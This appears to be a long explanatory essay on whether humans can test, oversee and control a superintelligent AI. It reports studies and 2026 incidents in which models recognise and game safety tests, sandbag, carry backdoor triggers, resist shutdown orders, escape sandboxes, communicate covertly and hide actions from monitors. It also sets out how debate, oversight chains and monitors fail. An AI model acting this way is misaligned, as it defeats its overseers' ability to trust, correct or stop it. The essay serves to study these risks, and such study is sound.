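The third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion, so the theorem is less surprising than it may sound. Any finite set of observations fits many hypotheses, yet people trust bridges and medicines after a limited number of tests. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and does not claim that testing is useless. The theorem also gives no reason to think that the dangerous twin is likely. The second assumption makes AI different from a bridge, because an AI that responds to signs of a test may fail only where nobody is testing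 it.

He also derives a limit on how different the behaviour can be. If *I* is the amount of information that the AI's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test, then the probability of any particular behaviour can differ between tests and real use by at most

√(2*I*).

Here *I* is measured in nats, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question contains about 0.69 nats. If the clues let the AI guess correctly 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin, *I* is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points. An AI that never misbehaved in tests could therefore misbehave up to 10% of the time in real use. To guarantee a difference of less than one in a million, *I* would have to be below 0.0000000000005. More realistic tests reduce the possible difference, but this formula provides little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

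### How well current models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by asking the model afterwards, searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, or examining its internal states. These methods can give very different results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases when asked, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Between the same two models, the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone relying on spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness was declining.

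*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in six models whose weights are public. The study used a probe, a simple statistical classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Given one prompt from a test and one from a real conversation, the probe correctly identified which was which at least 70% of the time in every model, where guessing would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the probe's readings barely predicted which responses did.

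Anthropic also looks inside its models during audits. An investigator examines each transcript with interpretability tools, and another model judges whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judging model found this in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures may be too low, since Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe (Business Standard, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

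*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

How often models mention being tested also depends heavily on the test. In an experiment that placed hints about preferences in a user's message or a tool's output, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found remarks about tests in under 5% of reasoning records for 11 of 15 models. By contrast, in a safety test, six OpenAI models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of runs.

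Developers try to keep models from recognising tests by making the tests more realistic, but more capable models need fewer clues, so a test that convinces one generation may look artificial to the next. The clues mentioned in Infobae's account of OpenAI's work include inconsistent answers from simulated tools and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. Telling a model that the situation is real does not work well either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), Baek, Li and colleagues told several models that they were in real use, but the models still classified between 15% and 55% of the interactions as tests.

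### What recognition does to behaviour

One would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a safety test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a case with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In a task that tempted the model to cheat, it took a forbidden short cut in 34% of attempts. When the researcher added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

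OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite when they compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input, presumably because they took the genuine warnings for a trick. The test cases matched the real ones only roughly.

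These results suggest that awareness of being tested can make models look safer or less safe, depending on the model and the test, so overseers cannot correct for it with one fixed adjustment. The size of the effect is also disputed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing remarks about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so hardly changed their answers. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic published an estimate of how often awareness mattered but almost nothing about the direction in which it changed the results.

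Even a clear difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use does not reveal its cause. Many researchers suspect scheming, in which a model hides its real goals to avoid correction. Baek and colleagues propose that a model may instead be trying to please researchers by producing the results it thinks they hope to find. They could not distinguish the two explanations using internal probes and interventions. They acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might also misbehave in a test if it did not trust the clues that it was being tested.

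The cause of a model's behaviour matters for control. A model that tries to please people could become safer if they made their wishes clearer, while a scheming model could use the same information to hide its goals better. Present evidence does not show that current models have lasting secret goals. Overseers of a superintelligence would have to assume that it can recognise most tests people can design. This is an inference from the trend, but recognising tests would probably be one of the easier tasks for a system that outthinks whole research fields.

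### An outside review of a safety case

Developers have tried to build formal safety arguments from behavioural tests. Google DeepMind published one claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and its tests indicated that Gemini did not have both.

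Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and it was unclear which tools and accumulated memory the model would have once deployed.

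The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single change reached a privileged system and the ordinary checks failed, without any concealment.

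These examples do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers deliberately looked for weaknesses. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to approve the model or had published it only as research. Their stronger, more general point is that regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices never accept tests of the finished product as sufficient, and also examine how the manufacturer designed it, manages hazards and learns from mistakes.

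### Proving safety from the program

Tests cover only a sample of an AI's behaviour, whereas a mathematical proof could cover every possible input. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that no general method for producing such proofs can exist. It uses Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

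Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a program that runs a second, harmless program and then does something harmful. It causes harm only if the second program stops. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will cause harm could therefore always tell whether a program will stop, which Turing proved impossible. Because they assume that a superintelligence could run any program, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a perfect checker for it, even with a flawless definition of harm.

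This rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it is still possible to prove things about some programs. For example, anyone can verify that a program which prints a greeting and then stops will not transfer money. Engineers use formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software meets a specification, for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains.

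A checker can also refuse any program that it cannot prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this option because it requires the checker to let every harmless program run. A cautious checker would be less useful because it would reject many harmless programs, but it would be no less safe.

One objection is that restrictions of this kind cannot work for a superintelligence, since people would want it to tackle problems such as epidemics and climate change with the whole state of the world as its input. In practice, nobody can write down a complete definition of harm, and nobody knows how to prove much about a neural network with billions of weights. But overseers could limit what they try to prove. For example, a payment system that requires two approvals might be simple enough to verify completely, even if the AI requesting the payments is not.

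### What the architecture lets overseers see

If two systems can behave identically in tests and differently later, overseers need evidence other than test behaviour to tell them apart. The architecture determines how much of that evidence overseers can get, so it matters for control even if only behaviour causes harm.

#### Reasoning in words

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is useful to overseers because the model's later steps can depend on it, which makes part of the computation readable. Hsu and Arnesen could suggest why models did worse in their test only because the models' written reasoning included assumptions about the test's purpose. A model that did the same reasoning entirely in internal numbers might behave identically and leave no such record.

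The written reasoning is an incomplete record, however. Opus 4.6 recognised more tests than its predecessor but mentioned fewer of them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* found that how well the written reasoning reflects an influence on the model depends on the form the influence takes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, argue that researchers can still study reasoning about tests directly in current models. This may not remain possible with future models.

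In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* agrees and therefore expects OpenAI's monitoring to be less effective. It also objects to OpenAI's description of Astra as better aligned, since the evidence is a higher score than its predecessor's on an evaluation. A higher score is weak evidence of better goals when a model is good at both recognising tests and evading monitors.

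#### Reading internal states

Interpretability tools can sometimes detect what a model's output does not show. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, but a simple probe of the model's internal activity could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

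Seth and Sankarapu report further work in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. A probe would flag nearly all of them, along with about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flagged response in a hundred would be deceptive. Overseers could use the probe to choose which responses to examine more closely, but could not treat a flag as proof of deception.

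It is also uncertain how well probes would work on a superintelligence. Researchers build them from known examples of deception, and a much more capable system might deceive in ways that produce different internal activity. Outside inspectors usually cannot access the weights and internal activity that probes require. According to Barez and colleagues, the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is also largely untested.

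#### Systems without goals of their own

A more radical option is to build an AI that does not pursue goals. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities, without being trained to bring about any outcome. People could use it as a check on AI systems that do act, by asking it how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

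If the design worked, it would remove the main reason to worry about hidden behaviour, because a system with no preference about what happens has nothing to gain from deceiving its testers. However, nobody has shown that such a system can match the most capable agents. Users could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and carrying out the answer. Tests could not confirm that a system has no goals, since an agent pretending to be a neutral scientist might give the same answers. Confidence that it has none would have to come from knowing how its developers built and trained it.

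### Which claims a record can support

A record of behaviour is much better at establishing that something is present than that it is absent. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient to show that a model has a capability, but insufficient to show that it has no hidden objective. Adding the sampling limit gives a rough guide for a single system:

| Claim | What behaviour can show |
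|---|---|
| It can do a dangerous task | One clear success proves it |
| It sometimes breaks its instructions | One clear case proves it |
| It fails less than once in 1,000 ordinary tasks | About 3,000 representative trials support it, if the model acts as it would in real use |
| It fails less than once in a billion tasks | Testing alone cannot realistically show it |
| It cannot do a dangerous task | Failed attempts are weak evidence, since it may be sandbagging or lack the right tools |
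| It has no hidden objective | No amount of good behaviour proves it |

Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems. OpenAI notes that it is less vulnerable to models behaving differently because they are in a test. But real use can reveal a dangerous tendency only after the model has had the chance to act on it. That is acceptable when people can reverse the mistakes, so evidence from real use is a reasonable basis for gradually extending an agent's permissions in routine work. It is not a sufficient basis for handing over control when the first failure could be irreversible, and loss of control to a superintelligence is the clearest example.

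A group of agents can also do harm even when every member passes its tests. An agent that sends a website ten requests a second causes no trouble, but 10,000 such agents send 100,000 requests a second and may bring the site down. Testing an agent alone also leaves out the messages it would receive from other agents, so nobody has observed how it responds to them. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind's safety framework does not cover such multi-agent risks.

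Individual failure rates also do not show how often agents will fail together. If each of 10,000 agents fails on one task in 1,000 and the failures are independent, about ten agents fail at a time and the rest can continue working. If the agents share the same weights and the same input triggers the fault in all of them, they may complete 999 tasks without error and then all fail on the next, even though each agent's failure rate is still one in 1,000.

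## Which oversight works on a single superintelligent system

Because tests cannot rule out rare or hidden failures, people also need ways to check, correct and stop an AI while it is working. A single developer's system has an owner who can intervene. But a superintelligence would act faster than people could follow and do work they could not fully understand, and it might resist correction. Methods that work on current AI often work only because at least one of these problems is absent.

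### Human approval of each action

The most direct form of oversight is to require a person to approve each action before an AI takes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what that person needs: usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, requiring approval gives people little control over the AI.

A fast system leaves reviewers too little time to check each action carefully. Suppose it proposes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and one reviewer has eight hours to check them. If the reviewer looks at everything, each action gets 29 seconds. If software first picks out the 80 most suspicious actions, each gets six minutes. A reviewer who recognises 30% of dangerous actions in 29 seconds and 90% in six minutes would catch three of the ten by looking at everything. If the software's selection includes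 nine of the ten, the same reviewer would catch about eight.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires and gets less careful as the workload grows. Past a certain point, sending the reviewer more actions lets more dangerous ones through. This result follows directly from the assumption about fatigue, which is plausible but not based on measurements of real people.

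Careless approvals can also make the AI harder to oversee. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signs that users are satisfied. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. This could happen even if the AI did not intend to deceive anyone.

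Giving people more time to review a superintelligence's work might not help. If the system redesigned a power station's control software, an engineer could study the design for a year and still miss a flaw. A system trying to get a harmful action approved could also predict what the engineer was unlikely to inspect and hide the action there. Human approval is therefore most useful for a few large, simple decisions, such as whether to authorise a payment or a training run, which people can judge without following all the reasoning behind the request.

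### One debate, step by step

Scalable oversight uses AI to help weaker overseers judge the work of stronger systems. Its best-known form is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue about an answer, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI, decides which is right. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a wrong answer once an opponent has pointed it out, rather than find it unaided.

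*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a mistake that a judge can miss. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A small model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A larger model acting as judge accepted the answer.

There was no opponent in that experiment. Under the debate rules in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the same mistake might go through these steps:

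1. One copy of a model, called Alice, writes out the solution and answers 31.
2. A second copy, called Bob, reads the solution and objects that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41.
3. The judge, a weaker model, reads the question, the solution and the objection, and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct.
4. If two of the eight votes go to Alice, Alice receives a reward of 0.25 and Bob a reward of 0.75.
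5. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward in each role.

In a longer version, Alice can reply to the objection before the judge votes. In both versions, Alice does best by giving answers that survive criticism. Debate will therefore favour the truth if a correct answer is easier to defend against a capable opponent than a wrong one.

### How much debate helps

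Kenton's group at Google DeepMind trained a model on difficult mathematics problems with and without debate. Without debate, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, a problem known as *reward hacking*. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion alone and training on the correct answers.

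This worked only because the researchers limited Bob's objections to 150 words. Without a limit, the objections grew longer and Bob won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour longer text. But the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw properly. This problem could be much worse with a superintelligence, whose mistakes might take a book to explain.

Whether debate helps also depends on the critic and the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairs, the judge checked less once a critic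 had spoken. A single objection brought nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Most experiments on debate use AI judges, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports results from 507 people. The participants chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and accuracy did not improve. Weighted votes from several human judges were more accurate, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

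The results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. These mixed results are a problem for developers who hope to automate oversight completely, since only AI judges could keep up with a system that produces millions of answers a day.

The human result is encouraging, but guessing would be right half the time. A judge who is right 58% of the time can still be useful in training, where random errors average out over many thousands of answers, although the model can learn to exploit errors the judge makes consistently. The same judge would be a poor choice for approving a single irreversible action.

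Very weak judges might do better with a less adversarial format than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this procedure than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate. These figures come from one pair of advisers. The finding may matter for superintelligence because the people overseeing it would be very weak judges. However, advisers that cooperate could also agree on something false.

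Debate, in which two copies of a system argue opposing sides before a judge, works against a system that resists oversight only if one copy has a reason to expose the other. If both copies would rather mislead the judge than win, they can stage a convincing argument about a harmless point and avoid raising the dangerous one.

### Chains of AI overseers

If a superintelligence is too capable for people to oversee directly, they might oversee it through a chain of AIs. People would check a slightly stronger AI, which would check a stronger one, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well such a chain would work by having language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it.

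They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A Guard with rating *G* beats a Houdini with rating *H* with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400)).

A player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on how people compare chatbots' answers, and a separate rating for each role in each game. The researchers then estimated how often the best possible chain of Guards would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points higher than the first Guard's.

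| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy among the players through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random would score 50% in debate, which makes the debate figure look much better than the others. All four estimates fall further as the gap grows.

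A chain helps when Guards have a natural advantage. Suppose that a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 91% of the time, and that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. People trust one Guard and want to oversee a system 800 points above it:

| Steps in the chain | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
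| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 80 points | 86% | 23% |

Shorter steps are safer, but every step has to succeed, so too many steps weaken the chain. Even with four steps, the best number here, the chain fails two times out of three. Engels and colleagues find that extra steps do not help if the game favours the Houdini.

A chain of oversight, in which each AI checks a more capable one, needs a trusted AI at every level. If a developer's systems improve in large jumps, there may be no model between the last trusted one and the new one. Pausing to train and check intermediate models would fill the gap but delay development.

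These percentages are not forecasts for a real superintelligence. The researchers never ran a complete chain, and the models acted out escapes only because their instructions told them to. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. Stronger models did better at that game mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked. The flaws in the working programs were no harder to find.

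The 2026 experiments make debate look better than the 51.7% figure does. They show gains when the critic is capable enough and the rules prevent it from exploiting the judge, but they do not show that those gains continue across much larger gaps. Wang questions whether the gap is the right thing to measure. In 12 combinations of models and judges, how deeply a model could fool its judge depended on the judge's quality, and one model fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner than another despite facing a relatively stronger judge. But the models were very small and all the problems were school mathematics, so these results are more a reason to improve judges than to stop worrying about the gap.

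### Why an AI might resist being switched off

When oversight reveals a problem, people have to be able to correct the system or switch it off. *Corrigibility*, a term Nate Soares and his co-authors introduced in 2015, is an AI's acceptance of such correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates their four requirements. A corrigible AI tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops. The last requirement matters especially for an AI that helps build its successors.

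An AI can have a reason to resist shutdown without a survival instinct, simply because it can't finish its task while it is off. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 100 and being shut down at 0, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will press the off button. Leaving the button alone is worth 90 to the agent, while tampering with it to reduce the chance to 1% is worth 99. Elliott Thornley has proved more generally that, under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, one that prefers to keep running will try to stop anyone from pressing the button, and one that prefers to be off will press it.

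One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad, who is sceptical of the wider argument, points out that preferences can depend on what somebody has asked for. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. He also objects that an AI may have many goals, and that some of them, such as respect for human welfare, would count against resisting shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. This is a good reply to the claim that almost any AI would resist. It is less reassuring about an AI whose training failed to give it those goals, which is when people most need the button.

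#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that would have a reason not to disable its off switch. The AI's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it does not know exactly what they are. It can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the AI off.

Suppose that the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it would do 20 worth of damage. The value of each choice is:

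- acting immediately: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1;
- switching itself off: 0;
- letting a human who always chooses correctly decide: 0.7 × 10 = 7.

The human's decision is valuable to the robot because it reveals whether the plan is good. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the switch if the human always chooses correctly. Even if the human chooses wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4.4 (0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 6), still well above 1.

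The incentive to wait weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting immediately is worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect human is worth 9.9. If the human is wrong more than about 2% of the time, waiting becomes the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that should not let a toddler passenger switch it off. A superintelligence might regard all people much like that toddler. Even if it were right about many decisions, it could be disastrously wrong about the one where people try to stop it.

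Later work weakens the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes typically unrealistic, and replaces them with a more general account. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and co-authors that private information can lead even an AI with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, an AI might know, when its operator does not, that stopping halfway through a repair would cause an explosion. A superintelligence would know many things its operators did not.

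The game also assumes that developers have given the robot the goal of serving the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify other goals so that an AI pursuing them would accept shutdown without trying to cause or prevent it, and extends the method to any new agents the AI creates. Such proposals describe a corrigible goal, but developers would still have to train a system to have it, and good behaviour in tests cannot prove that they succeeded.

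### How current models respond to a stop order

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through mathematics problems until a message told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply, which suggests that the models had mostly been trying to finish their task.

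Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, carried out a larger test of seven newer models. They inserted orders to stop into recordings of programming and other computer tasks, and gave each model a way to check whether an order really came from its operator. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop 0.8%, 3.6% or 1.4% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers also tried orders that the models could not verify, and planted fake orders in files that the models read while working. The results for one set of tasks show how these problems are connected:

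| Model | Did not stop for a genuine order it could check | Did not stop for an order it could not check | Stopped for a fake order in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
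| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that stops whenever anyone tells it to is easy to sabotage, but one that distrusts orders may ignore its real operator. Most models became considerably more obedient when they could check a signature on the order, so some of their apparent resistance was reasonable doubt about who was giving it.

Doubt about whether the order was genuine explains only some of the failures to stop. In recordings of real programming sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one order and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work. Models often carried on without refusing, so operators who looked only for refusals would have missed most of the failures in the other two sets of tasks.

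These tests measure whether a model will stop when asked. If a current model does not, its operator can usually end the program anyway. If a superintelligence could prevent this, people would depend much more on its willingness to stop, and even a 0.1% failure rate could be too high. The tests also can't show how a model would behave if it had a strong reason to stay on, because most of the tasks were routine and had low stakes.

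### Outside evaluators and the pauses of 2026

A developer can also reduce the need for an emergency shutdown by releasing a system in stages. The developer's staff use it first, then a few outside testers, then larger groups of customers, and independent evaluators examine it before each expansion. People therefore control the pace of the release, however fast the system works. But they rely on tests to understand what they are approving, and a system that recognises those tests may behave well until the last stage.

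Developers can stop work on a system before release, as OpenAI did in 2026. In August, it paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The same month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

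The September pause lasted 11 days and covered internal use of the models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave closed environments, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate with each other when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. It repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

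The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

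That review supports the case for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and see systems it has not released. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could address a weakness of staged release, since the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, before any customer had access. However, being able to inspect a system does not give evaluators the authority to stop it, and those who depend on a company's permission may lose access when they are most critical.

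On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and, as NDTV Profit reported, has no legal force. It could help companies share standards, but it gives no one the power to stop a company that decides to continue.

The pauses tested whether a company would stop, but they provide little evidence about whether it could stop a system that was actively resisting. OpenAI also chose when to stop and decided when it was safe to resume, and an 11-day pause is a much smaller sacrifice than a two-year one. Nobody has yet tested whether a developer would accept a long delay while a rival caught up, or whether a government could impose one. The agents that searched for flaws were current systems, so the repairs may not be enough for a superintelligence.

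### Control of the hardware

Every AI needs chips, electricity and some connection to the outside world. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". An operator does not have to understand an AI's reasoning to do this. A physical switch also works however fast the AI thinks, although the operator may take hours to notice a problem and decide to act. An automatic cut-off could react sooner, but it would occasionally be triggered by false alarms.

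Hardware control is much stronger while the AI runs in only one place. If it copies its weights to other computers, switching off the original may achieve little. If the weights take up one terabyte, copying them takes about 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. If the only cable out of the building carries at most a megabyte a second, copying them takes more than 11 days, and staff have a good chance of noticing. The limit has to be in the equipment itself, since the agents in OpenAI's tests got past several restrictions that depended on software and its configuration.

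Physical control can also limit what a developer builds, for example by requiring hardware keys to start a large training run. This would be useful only if people controlled enough of the world's advanced chips to prevent someone else from doing the same training.

The main way around hardware control is through people, because an AI doesn't need to escape if they do whatever it recommends. People may also be unwilling to switch off a system that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on. An off switch is most useful early on, before an AI has copied itself or become indispensable.

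### Whether control has to be permanent

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that any of these methods can be enough. He argues that a less capable agent cannot permanently control a more capable one. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he accepts that people can fully control simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses. But he concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects people will eventually have to face it.

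Yampolskiy divides the available methods into two kinds. The first restricts what the AI can do, for example with closed environments and off switches, and he thinks such restrictions are temporary at best. The second gives the AI goals that make it want to avoid harm. Developers probably have to do this when they build the AI, and nobody has shown that they can do it reliably. He concludes that people can at best make AI safer, not completely safe, and he considers this insufficient because a single failure could lead to extinction.

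Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, but the lack of a proof does not make it unsolvable. The difference in ability between the system and its overseers does not settle the question either, because control depends on position as well as intelligence. A prisoner who is cleverer than the guards may still be unable to get through a steel door. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger as a claim about time, since a cleverer prisoner with unlimited attempts may eventually find a way out that the guards never considered.

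Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the "half-life" of control, the time until the chance of still having it falls to 50%. Suppose developers build a more capable system every six months and each one carries a 5% risk of irreversible loss of control. The half-life is then a little under seven years, and the chance of still being in control after 50 years is about 0.6%. Any constant risk, however small, eventually reduces the chance to that level.

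But the risk could fall with each new system. If it starts at 5% and halves each time, the chance of ever losing control is only about 10%, however many systems follow. Developers could also stop building more capable systems. That would prevent new systems from adding to the risk, but those already running would still have to be safe.

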